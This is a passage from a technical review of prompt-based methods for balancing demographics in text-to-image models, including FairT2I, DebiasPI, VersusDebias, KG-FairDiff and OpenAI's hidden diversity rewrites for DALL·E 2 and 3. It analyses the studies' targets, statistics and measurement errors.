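| CEO | 19.5% | 33.0% | 41.2% | 46.5% | 50% |
| Computer programmer | 4.5% | 17.8% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 50% |
| Nurse | 97.7% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 50% |

A temperature below 1 exaggerates the imbalance, much as a high guidance scale does in theory.

The formula fails for groups that the statistics leave out. Sakurai and Sato include non-binary CEOs in their worked description, but the employment table they use lists only women's share. If an operator enters zero for non-binary people, no finite temperature will produce a prompt for one, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

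### One draw, held for the whole image

The mathematical argument behind FairT2I is weaker than the method itself. Sakurai and Sato start from the mixture formula and work out the direction in which an unfinished picture x should move to become more probable:

∇ log p(x | prompt) = sum over z of p(z | x, prompt) · ∇ log p(x | z, prompt)

Each term on the right pulls the picture toward one group. The weight p(z | x, prompt) is the probability that the unfinished picture belongs to that group. As a woman's face takes shape, the weight for women rises toward 1 and the pull toward men weakens.

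Those weights are hard to calculate, so Sakurai and Sato replace them with the fixed target shares p(z | prompt). This assumes the image carries no information about the group, which can't be true of a visible trait like apparent gender. If it were true, naming a group in the prompt would not affect the image.

If a program added up the pulls of all groups with fixed weights, it would move every picture toward all of them at once. Suppose a single number describes a face, with men's faces clustered around −2 and women's around +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An even mixture has two clusters, and only 16% of its faces lie between −1 and 1. Averaging the two pulls instead produces a single cluster around 0, with 68% of the faces between −1 and 1, so most of the output would be blends of the two groups.

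FairT2I avoids this because the program draws one value, writes it into the prompt and keeps it for every denoising step. If the program requests a woman with probability 0.5 and the model then generates from its distribution for the resulting prompt, the finished images follow the mixture formula exactly. This follows from the law of total probability and requires no assumption about what can be inferred from the picture.

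I think the method works on finished images because it uses only one draw per image. Averaging over several draws within one image, or drawing a new value at each step, would move the method toward the blend. Sakurai and Sato instead present the single draw as an estimate of the full sum that takes little compute, and write that more draws would make the estimate less noisy.

The result is only exact for the requests, though. The model can still draw the wrong group, and FairT2I doesn't correct for that.

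### How close FairT2I came to its targets

Sakurai and Sato tested FairT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating 200 images for each of 50 occupations and labeling them with FairFace. Their score is the square root of the alignment error. With two groups, dividing the score by √2 gives the gap from the target in percentage points.

When the target was equal shares, the gender score fell from 0.2056 to 0.0123, which means the gap shrank from 14.5 points to 0.9. But the score pools all 10,000 images, so mostly male and mostly female occupations could have cancelled each other out.

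The race score fell less, from 0.3907 to 0.1864, possibly in part because the categories didn't match. FairFace has seven race labels, but the language model's most common list for occupations had six groups. That list included Indigenous people, who have no FairFace label, left out Indian people, who do, and had one Asian group where FairFace has two. If the program drew equally from lists like this one, the images could be unevenly spread across FairFace's seven labels even if every image showed the requested group.

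The tests against US employment statistics are more informative because they score each occupation separately. Converted to percentage points, the gaps between the measured and target shares of women were:

| Occupation | Target share of women | No intervention | Fair Diffusion | FairT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 33.0% | 25.7 | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Computer programmer | 17.8% | 11.7 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
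| Doctor | 44.5% | 27.2 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Nurse | 86.8% | 12.7 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| Housekeeper | 87.7% | 10.3 | 11.3 | 0.9 |

With 200 images, chance alone could explain all five of FairT2I's gaps. This is good evidence that naming the group in the prompt can achieve unequal target ratios, at least for gender in simple headshots. It also suggests that Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually generates a male nurse when the prompt specifies one.

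Fair Diffusion did worse, perhaps partly because of how Sakurai and Sato set it up. They steered gender and race at the same time, used an edit scale of 3 instead of the 4 in the developers' example, and included "non-binary person", a phrase that Friedrich and colleagues had found to work poorly.

Race was harder to control. FairT2I lowered the score from 1.02 to 0.20 for housekeepers and from 0.61 to 0.07 for CEOs. For nurses it fell only from 0.20 to 0.15, a change small enough to be due to chance. Fair Diffusion came closer to the target for both doctors and nurses.

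### Two user studies

In the first study, Sakurai and Sato compared the language model with people by asking 25 annotators to list possible biases for 50 occupations and for 50 prompts from Parti Prompts, a general test set with entries such as "a cow". Five people worked on each prompt. For occupations, each group of five listed about nine categories in total, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the general prompts, each group listed 10.5 categories on average, somewhat more than Claude, but the average person listed only 2.8.

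So the language model was far more thorough than one person and roughly as thorough as five. It listed race for every occupation, while all five annotators left it out for four of the 50. But the study only counted suggestions and didn't check whether image models are skewed on the categories listed. Much of the agreement also came from Claude copying the example in its instructions, which its gender list matched for 46 of the 50 occupations.

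For the second study, 100 raters scored images that Stable Diffusion 3.5-large had generated from the general prompts. They used a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Diversity | Quality | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance (scale 1) | 3.42 | 2.78 | 3.15 |
| Guidance scale 4 | 2.70 | 3.69 | 3.83 |
| Guidance scale 7 | 2.74 | 3.75 | 3.86 |
| FairT2I | 3.64 | 3.83 | 3.68 |

FairT2I produced more varied pictures without the drop in quality that comes from turning guidance off. It scored lower than ordinary guidance on matching the prompt, although Sakurai and Sato conclude that it didn't compromise the match. They tested only whether FairT2I scored higher than each alternative, and got p-values of 0.998 and 1.000 against the two ordinary guidance settings. Values that close to 1 mean it scored significantly lower. The CLIP score also fell, from 30.09 at guidance scale 4 to 28.35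 with FairT2I.

The loss is small, and the raters often disagreed with one another. The study also provides little evidence about demographics, since many of the prompts contain no people and "diversity" could mean a different kind of aeroplane or a different time of day.

### Target-based prompting: looking up the shares

Nizam and Davis use the language model more extensively. In their system, the user chooses a scope, such as the US or the whole world. GPT-4o then returns the relevant groups, their proportions, its sources and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program saves all of this in a file so anyone can later check which target it used.

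The example for "doctor" is 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% Other, with a confidence of 0.82. If the confidence is too low, or no statistics exist, the program falls back to equal shares for the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Users can replace this fallback with their own proportions or choose it from the start.

Storing the sources makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. The confidence score is the language model's rating of its own answer, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the proportions may be inaccurate or biased. The "Other" category is also awkward because it makes up almost a fifth of the target for doctors but doesn't describe any particular appearance, so a prompt based on it leaves the appearance up to the image model's defaults.

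### Quotas and random draws

Once it has a target, the program sets a quota of images for each group. In a batch of N images, a group with target share q gets q·N images, rounded to a whole number. For 50 doctors, the exact figures are 27.6 White, 9.85 Asian, 2.9 Black and 9.65 Other. The program can round all four down and give the three remaining images to the groups with the largest fractional parts. The final quotas are 27 White, 10 Asian, 3 Black and 10 Other.

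Setting a quota of prompts for each group removes random variation in how often each group is requested. For 50 images and three equal target shares, random draws alone produce an average alignment error of about 0.013. A quota of 17, 17 and 16 reduces that to about 0.0003.

Quotas don't correct for an image model that follows some requests better than others. If 95% of requests for women and 80% of requests for men succeed, an even split of requests still gives 57.5% women on average. For a batch of 50, quotas lower the standard error from 7.0 percentage points to 4.6, but the average stays at 57.5%.

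The quota rule has a bigger problem with small batches. For four images with the doctor target, it always specifies two White doctors, one Asian, one Other and no Black doctors. Random draws would specify at least one Black doctor in about 21% of such batches. If a service made one image per request, the quota rule would always specify a White doctor. Quotas therefore suit large sets of images, while random draws suit a public service that handles many small requests, unless it keeps a running count across requests.

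### Results on four models

Nizam and Davis tested 36 prompts: 30 occupations and six other descriptions, such as "a friendly person" and "a person without stable housing". Their main model was Realistic Vision 5.1, for which they generated 6,600 images. They repeated the occupation test with equal shares on three more models. The typical gap in this table comes from dividing the alignment error by three, for the three skin-tone groups, and taking the square root:

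| Model | Average error before | Average error after | Typical gap per skin-tone group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 | 21 → 10 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 | 22 → 7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 11 → 6 points |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 10 → 5 points |

The error fell on every model and for every group of occupations. On the main model it fell by 77%, which roughly halves the typical gap. The remaining gap of ten points is still large for a method that controls its requests to within a single image, so most of it must come from how the image model draws each group or how the software measures skin tone.

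Some of the printed percentages for DALL·E 2 are wrong. Nizam and Davis report reductions of 80.3%, 64.2% and 82.1% for high-, moderate- and low-status jobs. Their own errors give different figures:

| Jobs | Error before | Error after | Printed reduction | Recomputed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status | 0.0371 | 0.0168 | 80.3% | 54.7% |
| Moderate-status | 0.0265 | 0.0029 | 64.2% | 89.1% |
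| Low-status | 0.0240 | 0.0002 | 82.1% | 99.2% |
| Average | 0.029 | 0.007 | 77.3% | 77.3% |

The average is correct, but the method helped high-status jobs least on this model, whereas the printed figures put moderate-status jobs last.

The error of 0.0002 is also suspiciously small, because with 50 images per occupation even the best possible split has an error of about 0.0003. The score probably comes from pooling the images of all ten low-status jobs, in which case a job with too many light-skinned people could offset one with too few.

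### Race in the prompt, skin tone in the image

The occupation prompts name races, as in "a doctor who is Black or African American", but the measurements are of skin tone. Because of this mismatch, Nizam and Davis say they calculate alignment error only when the target is a mix of skin tones.

The headline errors, which are for occupations, don't seem to follow that rule. According to the appendix, the equal-shares setting for occupations gives equal weight to the groups that the language model returns, which are races. If so, the program requested equal numbers of, say, White, Asian, Black and Other doctors, but the score compared the results with one third each of light, medium and dark skin. Equal shares by race wouldn't necessarily produce that mix. The drop from 0.129 to 0.030 shows that skin tones became much more even, but it doesn't measure how well the images matched what the program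 requested.

The tests with unequal targets have the same limitation. In the *intermediate* setting, the target is halfway between the language model's statistics and equal shares. For high-status jobs, this gave 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark skin. The dark share was under 2% with no intervention and 30% with equal shares, so the results fall in the right order. But the dark share rose by only 4 percentage points from the intermediate setting to equal shares, and a user who wanted a particular share couldn't have predicted the result from the target.

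The *extreme* setting was a stress test with a target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people. Of 50 images for high-status prompts, 43 showed people with type VI skin, the darkest type, and none showed people with type IV or V.

The shift is large and in the intended direction. However, the quota called for only 40 Black people, so at least three of the people with type VI skin came from requests for other groups. The model also gave nearly all the Black people the darkest skin tone, although real Black people have a wide range of skin tones. Images can therefore meet a racial quota without showing the range of skin tones within a group.

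Requesting skin tones directly avoids the mismatch. For abstract prompts such as "a smiling person", over 80% of the people had type I or II skin by default, and the fallback brought all six types close to equal shares. Someone who mainly cares about visible skin tone should probably use skin-tone descriptions even when statistics by race are available.

### Newer image generators

The main tests of both systems used fairly old image models. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) used a language model to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The rewritten prompts made the images significantly more diverse and less biased, where bias meant an unfair deviation from population statistics. For short prompts, the images showed different interpretations of the request, not just superficial variations.

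The method worked particularly well on the less advanced generators, so results from older models may overstate the benefit for newer ones. The method had trouble representing people with disabilities. Peinl also found that rewriting an elaborate prompt sometimes produced images that didn't match what the user wanted, which fits the lower prompt-match ratings in the FairT2I study.

### Equal shares, statistics or the user's choice

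Both systems accept any target, so someone has to choose one. Nizam and Davis don't say which target is correct. They argue only that the choice should be visible. The disagreement is about whether a picture of "a CEO" should reflect who holds the job now or who could hold it.

Sakurai and Sato point out that today's workforce reflects discrimination and unequal access to education, so a generator that copies it also copies the results of that unfairness. Equal shares avoid this. They also need no data, so they can be used for prompts like "a smiling person".

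One objection is that equal shares can mislead. If half of the computer programmers in the pictures are women, compared with 18% in the US workforce, a viewer might conclude that the imbalance no longer exists. In a historical scene, equal shares may be inaccurate.

Equal shares are less neutral than they sound, because whoever writes the list of groups determines the proportions. In the FairT2I study, the language model listed five to seven racial groups, depending on the occupation. Equal shares would make White people 20% of the images with the shortest list and 14% with the longest. The longest list also separated South Asian from Asian, which would raise their combined share from 20% to 29%.

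Matching workforce statistics lets people check the target against a published source. It can also be a large improvement on the default, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 was almost 26 points away from the US share of female CEOs. Sakurai and Sato argue that images should be at least as balanced as the real workforce. Workforce statistics seem the most sensible target for a picture meant to show a particular country's workforce.

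The main objection is that it preserves existing inequality, since about 82% of the programmers would still be men. It also requires choosing whose statistics to use. National figures suit a user in that country but may look strange to someone elsewhere. World figures seem fairer for a service with users everywhere, and Nizam and Davis use them by default when they exist. But racial categories differ between countries, so a worldwide breakdown of an occupation by race is hard to define, let alone find.

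Even for one country, the figures depend on decisions about categories. Sakurai and Sato's US target for doctors is 64.6% White, almost ten points higher than in Nizam and Davis's example. US statistics allow Hispanic people to be of any race, so the published percentages overlap, and Sakurai and Sato rescaled them to add up to 100%. Nizam and Davis's example has a large "Other" group instead.

Some statistics make poor targets even when they are accurate. Nizam and Davis refused to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" because arrests partly reflect how the police operate. They used equal shares of the six skin types instead. That seems right, but the same argument applies to some degree to employment figures, because hiring also reflects how employers treat people.

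Letting the user choose the demographic ratio avoids imposing one on everyone. A textbook publisher may want equal shares, while a journalist illustrating an article about the gender gap in engineering may want the actual shares. But a user can also exclude a group entirely, a danger Nizam and Davis acknowledge. The people who see the pictures, or belong to the groups in them, have no say in the choice.

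Letting users choose the target ratios also doesn't settle what they should be, because many people will never change the settings. FairT2I's sliders start at equal shares, and for most users that default would be the target, so an operator still has to choose a default and justify it.

FairT2I's temperature and the intermediate setting in target-based prompting, a halfway mix, both offer a compromise between equal shares and statistics. For female CEOs they give almost the same target, 41.2% at T = 2 and 41.5% with the halfway mix. They differ for groups that are missing from the data. If the list is male, female and non-binary, and the statistics put non-binary people at zero, the halfway mix still gives them one image in six, while the temperature formula gives them none. The mix therefore suits an operator who wants a compromise that includes every listed group.

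## DebiasPI and related systems: correcting later prompts from earlier results

FairT2I and target-based prompting choose which groups to request before generating any images, so they cannot correct for a model that draws the wrong group. A program that uses feedback can correct for this. It generates an image, labels the person in it, compares the running totals with the target, and requests the groups that are still missing.

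Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DebiasPI*, built a loop of this kind for a newsroom editor who uses a commercial image generator and can't retrain it. They tested it on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The loop has five steps:

1. The user sets a count for each group, such as five women and five men.
2. The program sends the text to illustrate, along with the groups and their remaining counts. The model picks a group and generates an image.
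3. The program finds out which group the image shows and lowers that group's count by one.
4. When a count reaches zero, the program tells the model to stop generating that group.
5. The run ends when every count is zero.

Step 3 can be done in two ways. One uses what Bonna and colleagues call the model's "internal belief". The program simply asks the model which group the person belongs to and reads the answer, though they describe this as probing the model's internal state. The answer may describe the intended person rather than the one in the picture, in which case the loop only counts requests, as a quota does.

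The other way is to run an external classifier on the finished image. For gender, Bonna and colleagues recommend LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. For skin tone, their software finds the pixels of the face, averages their colour and matches the average to the ten-step Monk scale.

### A ten-image run

In this made-up run, the target is five women and five men. An external classifier labels the images and makes one mistake, on image 4.

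| Image | Groups allowed | Person shown | Label | Women left | Men left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Man | Man | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Both | Man | Man | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Both | Woman | Woman | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Both | Woman | Man | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Both | Man | Man | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | Both | Man | Man | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | Women | Woman | Woman | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | Women | Woman | Woman | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | Women | Woman | Woman | 1 | 0 |
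| 10 | Women | Woman | Woman | 0 | 0 |

The program reports a perfect split, but the images show six women and four men.

The order of the images is also a problem. The model's bias determines the gender mix until one group is full, so the last four images all show women. If each image illustrates a different headline, the person's gender depends partly on where the headline stood in the list. Bonna and colleagues suggest splitting a long run into smaller ones with the same ratio so that the totals converge sooner. This also mixes the groups more evenly.

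Suppose image 8 had shown a man instead. The men's count is already zero, and Bonna and colleagues give no rule for this case. The program could discard the image and generate another, or keep it and miss the target.

### Tests on news headlines

Bonna and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 headlines about career success, with no names and no mention of gender or race. When they asked DALL·E 3 to illustrate each headline, it drew men for all but three, and about 90% of the men were White.

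Listing race options, or gender and race options, in the prompt led DALL·E 3 to draw two panels in 93 of 200 images, one showing the person before success and one after. Sometimes the panels showed different people. Skin tone changed between the panels in 14 images, always from darker to lighter. A simple count of faces would have scored such an image as diverse.

The later prompts therefore asked for a single person facing forward. Bonna and colleagues first ran them without the counting step, to see how well the model could balance the groups by itself. Each row covers 200 images:

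| Added to the prompt | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original wording) | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| A list of two genders | 71% | 29% |
| The same list, with 50% requested for each | 56% | 44% |
| A list of nine races | 54% | 46% |
| The same list, with equal shares requested | 52% | 48% |

With 200 images, the margin of error near an even split is about seven points, so the last three rows are all compatible with a 50/50 split. DALL·E 3 also hung when asked for more than five images at a time, and a batch of five can't be split evenly. If every batch had three men and two women, 60% of the people shown would be men. For gender, counting therefore mostly removes a small remaining error.

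Counting made more difference for race. Without it, DALL·E 3 drew too few Southeast Asian, Indigenous and Pacific Islander people even when the prompt requested equal shares. In a run of 50 images with only a list of races, the groups ranged from one Pacific Islander to ten Black people. With counting and a uniform target, every group got five or six images.

Two more 50-image runs had unequal targets. One requested 90% women and produced 45 women and five men, which a separate gender classifier confirmed. The other supposedly requested 90% White people but produced 40 (80%). The program's actual target was probably 40, because a target of 45 would have left only five images for the other eight groups, and each of them got at least one.

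These results are encouraging, but the loop stops only when its own counts match the target, so every finished run scores perfectly on those counts. The independent check on the gender run is therefore better evidence than the exact race totals.

### Racial balance and skin tone

Listing races improved the gender balance at least as much as listing genders did, but it worsened the balance of skin tones. When Bonna and colleagues used the loop to control race, the skin tones they measured were all medium brown.

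The measurement may explain part of this. A set with equal numbers from nine races should include both White and Black faces, so it would be surprising if they all had medium-brown skin. Averaging the colour of a whole face, including shadows, could hide some of the variation in skin tone.

Prompting directly for "dark tan", "pale tan", "purely black", "warm brown" or "white fair" skin gave a wider spread of skin tones, but not the full Monk scale. Even with a target heavily skewed toward light skin, DALL·E 3 produced none of the four palest Monk shades. Repeatedly prompting for a missing group doesn't help if the model never generates it or the classifier never recognises it. Each run also had only 50 images, as Bonna and colleagues acknowledge.

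### Calibrating in advance

An operator who already knows the steering success rates, a for women and b for men, can solve for the request rate q instead of checking each image:

q = (t − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

With a = 0.95, b = 0.80 and a target t of 50% women, q is 0.40. Out of 100 requests, the 40 for women give 38 women and 2 men on average, and the 60 for men give 48 men and 12 women. That adds up to 50 of each.

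No request rate can achieve the target if the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1. When a + b is more than 1, this happens if the target is below 1 − b or above a. If a + b equals 1, naming a group has no effect on the result, and the formula divides by zero.

Nurses in the Fair Diffusion test seem to be such a case, since at least 68% of the requests for men produced women. A loop that discards surplus images could still reach an even split, but it would have to generate at least three images for every man.

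The cost is usually much lower. Suppose someone needs 50 women and 50 men, the success rates are again 0.95 and 0.80, and every label is correct:

| Method | Images generated | Women in the final 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 requests for women, 60 for men, no feedback | 100 | Usually 43–57 |
| Feedback, filling the women's count first | About 112 | 50 |
| Feedback, filling the men's count first | About 102 | 50 |

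Starting with the group that the model generates less reliably takes fewer images. If that group is men, failed requests for men produce women who still count toward the women's total, but once that total is full, the extra women have to be discarded. DebiasPI leaves the order to the model, so it can't reduce the number of images this way.

Calibration needs a pilot run to estimate the two rates. With 100 test requests for each gender, errors in these estimates add a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points to the final share. With more than two groups, the two rates become a table of how often a request for each group produces every other group, and the program has to solve a system of equations to find the request rates. If the solution includes a negative request rate, the target can't be achieved.

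He, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, calibrate by trial and error instead. Their method steers Stable Diffusion's noise estimate away from text descriptions of overrepresented groups. They repeatedly generate 100 images, label them with CLIP and adjust each group's weight according to how far its share is from the target.

For prompts about a "person", the share of men fell from 74% to 48% after one round and was 49% after two. Stronger stereotypes were harder to remove. The share of men fell from 100% to 64% for CEOs and from 90% to 65% for politicians. Calibration took about 5–20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and must be repeated for every new prompt.

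### VersusDebias: learning which words to add

*VersusDebias* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calibrates once per image model and saves the results for later use. It covers gender, race and age for 103 occupations, with 20 prompts for each.

The program first generates images from neutral prompts and labels them with a language model that can read images. For each occupation, it compares the measured share of each group with a target based on US employment statistics for gender and age and world population figures for race. It puts the groups that fall below their targets on a list for that occupation. It then generates new images using the words on the list, measures again and adds any groups that are still below target. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the list whose images came closest to the target.

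When a user later types a prompt, a small language model finds the occupation, checks whether the prompt already states an attribute, and matches the occupation to the nearest of the 103 occupations. The program then draws one entry at random from that occupation's list and adds it to the prompt. If 8 of the 20 entries were "female", it would add that word 40% of the time.

The program never calculates a or b. If the model often fails to produce women when prompted to, women stay underrepresented and the program adds "female" to the list again, which raises the request rate. The same process can correct for off-target changes. Luo and colleagues note that SDXL-Turbo produced far fewer women for "a South Asian tennis player" than for "a tennis player". A method that sets race and gender separately would miss this, but VersusDebias measures both in the finished images.

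They tested it on 122 occupations that weren't in the calibration set. The score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the list of measured shares points in the same direction as the list of target shares, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.0 | 87.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.7 | 89.8 |
| PixArt-Σ | 71.8 | 88.1 |

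The improvement is consistent, but the scale gives fairly high scores even to uneven splits. Against an even target, a 60:40 split scores 98, and an all-male set of images still scores 71. The gender score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 91.4 to 95.1, which would be equivalent to moving from 72:28 to 66:34 if the target were even. Most of the gain came from race and age.

PixArt-Σ started slightly behind Stable Diffusion 1.5 and finished ahead. Luo and colleagues attribute this to PixArt-Σ's better prompt-following, which makes sense because a correction made through the prompt can only work if the model follows the prompt.

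Adding only one word to the prompt may be a weakness of VersusDebias. PreciseDebias, an earlier system that adds both gender and race at fixed rates, scored 95.6 for race on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 87.6 for VersusDebias. But PreciseDebias did worse on gender and age. It used the same gender rates for every occupation and didn't control age.

Learning lists of 20 entries took 8.9 hours on one consumer graphics card. Learning lists of 100 took 42.7 hours and raised the overall score on new occupations by only about one point. An operator would have to relearn the lists for each new image model.

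### KG-FairDiff: a loop that checks only the prompt

*KG-FairDiff* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also describes a loop, but its feedback comes from the prompt text. The system stores about 1,200 facts in a knowledge graph, a network of statements that each have a subject, a relation and an object. Some record stereotypes, such as that nurses are women. Others contradict stereotypes or link a culture to its clothing and customs.

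The program retrieves the five facts closest to the user's prompt, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new prompt from 0 to 1 for bias, inclusiveness and cultural appropriateness. The program accepts the new prompt if it scores at least 0.75 and its similarity to the original is at least 0.80. Otherwise GPT-4o rewrites it again, up to five times.

The paper proves a limit on the number of rounds, assuming that each rewrite raises the score by at least ε until it reaches the threshold γ. Starting from a score of S₀, the number of rounds T satisfies

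T ≤ ⌈(γ − S₀) / ε⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A prompt that starts at 0.35 and gains at least 0.1 each time needs at most four rounds to reach 0.75.

The proof guarantees little, because a language model may not improve the score every time, and the proof ignores the similarity test, which a high-scoring prompt can still fail. In practice, the cap of five rounds ends the loop, and the program then uses the latest prompt even if it failed both tests.

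The bigger limitation is that the loop never counts the people in the images, so the program cannot detect when the new wording fails to change them. A single model both writes and grades the prompts, a circularity that the paper acknowledges.

The evaluation used 100 prompts covering 50 occupations, with ten images per prompt before and after rewriting. The scores below measure each prompt's typical gap from equal shares, averaged over all prompts, so lower is better. For gender, a score of 0.20 means an average gap of 20 percentage points from an even split.

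| Generator | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.20 → 0.15 |
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.27 → 0.23 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.27 → 0.24 |
| Zimage | 0.29 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| SD Lightning | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.14 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.01 | 0.19 → 0.17 |
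| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
| GPT-5-image | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.20 → 0.15 |

Most of the gaps shrank, usually modestly. Across the pooled images for all occupations, age balance improved on seven of the eight generators and gender balance on five, but race balance improved on only three. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the pooled gender gap grew from 4 points to 18.

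At least two entries look doubtful. GPT-Image-1 and GPT-5-image have identical results, so there are probably only seven distinct sets. Gemini 3 Pro's gender score of 0.01 also seems too low. With ten single-person images per prompt, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12, although the half of the prompts that asked for groups would vary less by chance.

The rewritten prompts can also change far more than demographics. One request for a group of smiling doctors became a long paragraph with Korean specialists in traditional dress, vintage cameras and a debate about a North Korean talk show. The study did not test GPT-4o rewriting prompts without the graph, so it isn't clear how much the 1,200 facts help.

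### Keeping count across users

DebiasPI suits an editor who needs 50 pictures, but most people using a public service want one or a few. To control the overall demographic mix, the operator would need to keep a shared count across users.

Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) designed a system like this in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*. It limits how many relevant images may pass before each group appears again. Every image counts toward the limits of the groups it doesn't show, and the program names a group in the prompt only when that group is close to its limit. Prompts that already specify a group don't count.

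In the paper's example, the prompt is "Generate business leader" and each of four racial groups must appear within 50 images. If the model keeps drawing Asian people, the program does not intervene until only three images remain before the deadline. It then requests the other three groups one after another.

This guarantees that every group appears, but not that the mix is balanced. With these deadlines, one group could still make up 94% of the images. Shorter deadlines give tighter control, and a deadline of four would force the groups into strict rotation. Even the basic guarantee holds only if the model follows every request and every label is right. The published evidence that enforcement works is mainly one row of example images.

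A service would also need a separate count for each kind of prompt. If doctors and nurses shared a count, a run of male doctors could make the program request women for the next several nurses, leaving both occupations as stereotyped as before.

### Errors in the labels

A loop adjusts the prompts until the labels match the target ratio, so any consistent labelling error carries over into the images. At the error rates that Lyu and colleagues found for FairFace, a loop that stops when 50% of the images are labelled as women would produce about 56% women. An operator who knew those rates could compensate by stopping at 45%.

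Relying on the model's own answers can be worse. If DALL·E 3 always reported the group it was meant to draw, the program would record an equal split even if many requests had failed.

For age, it isn't clear which labels to trust. Bonna and colleagues ran two age classifiers on their images. Both put most people in the 34–64 range, but one put nearly all the rest, about 40% of the total, at 19–34, while the other put them under 19. People who inspected images by hand thought most showed young adults. A loop using the first classifier would request more teenagers, while one using the second would count plenty already.

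Labelling also takes time, and each request depends on the label of the previous image, so a strict loop can't generate a whole batch at once. Generating images in small batches and updating the counts after each batch would be faster, but would produce a few more surplus images.

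## DALL·E and Gemini: hidden diversity instructions in public services

In July 2022, OpenAI began adding demographic words to prompts for DALL·E 2, its public image generator, when the prompts didn't specify demographics, as with "firefighter". Users weren't shown the altered text. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* described the change only as "a new technique" for making images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population".

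The announcement included one result, from an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also didn't publish the number of users or the prompts. Users might call a set of pictures diverse if it had one Black woman among nine white men, so the result doesn't show the share of any group.

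### Reading the hidden words off a sign

Users worked out what the technique did by asking for pictures of signs without specifying the text. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes three tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. When he typed "a person holding a sign that says", DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

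The trick works because the prompt ends where the sign's text would begin. If a program adds "black" to the end, the image model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and writes that word on the sign. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that readable text rarely appears in generated images unless it is in the prompt.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that if a prompt described a generic person, the system instructed DALL·E 2 to add a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". This method is close to FairT2I, but uses the world population as the target.

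OpenAI didn't publish its categories or weights, and it declined to give New Scientist access to test the system. Two of Zhang's three signs included "black", but people tend to share striking results, so a few examples can't show how often the system added each word. The stick figure is more informative because the system assigned a race to a figure with no visible race, an early case of adding demographics where they didn't belong.

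### DALL·E 3: a language model writes the prompt

With DALL·E 3, OpenAI gave this job to a language model. Users typed their requests into ChatGPT, and GPT-4 wrote a more detailed prompt for the image model. In an early trial, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI therefore changed ChatGPT's system prompt so that GPT-4 would describe a more diverse range of people when a request didn't specify their appearance.

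The company also tried passing the text through a second language model. It scored each set-up on how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted:

| ChatGPT's system prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the tuned system prompt and no second rewrite, citing speed, performance and user experience. That set-up gained 3.2 points over the original, while the best set-up gained 16.3. The scores combine several tasks and are meaningful only relative to one another. They also rate the prompts rather than the images, so they don't show what share of the images depicted each group.

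GPT-4 sometimes added unrequested people or human features. In one prompt about tiny potato kings, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. In another test, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the background as well as the man.

A description of one person can also affect someone else in the picture. OpenAI tested a prompt that placed a female violinist of unspecified race next to a male guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, though describing him as African had no such effect. To control a whole scene, a language model may therefore have to describe everyone in it.

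OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own or go against a user's preferences. It also wrote that its choices might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". Without a stated target, outsiders can measure the demographic shares in the generated images but can't calculate an alignment error.

### OpenAI's 2025 measurements

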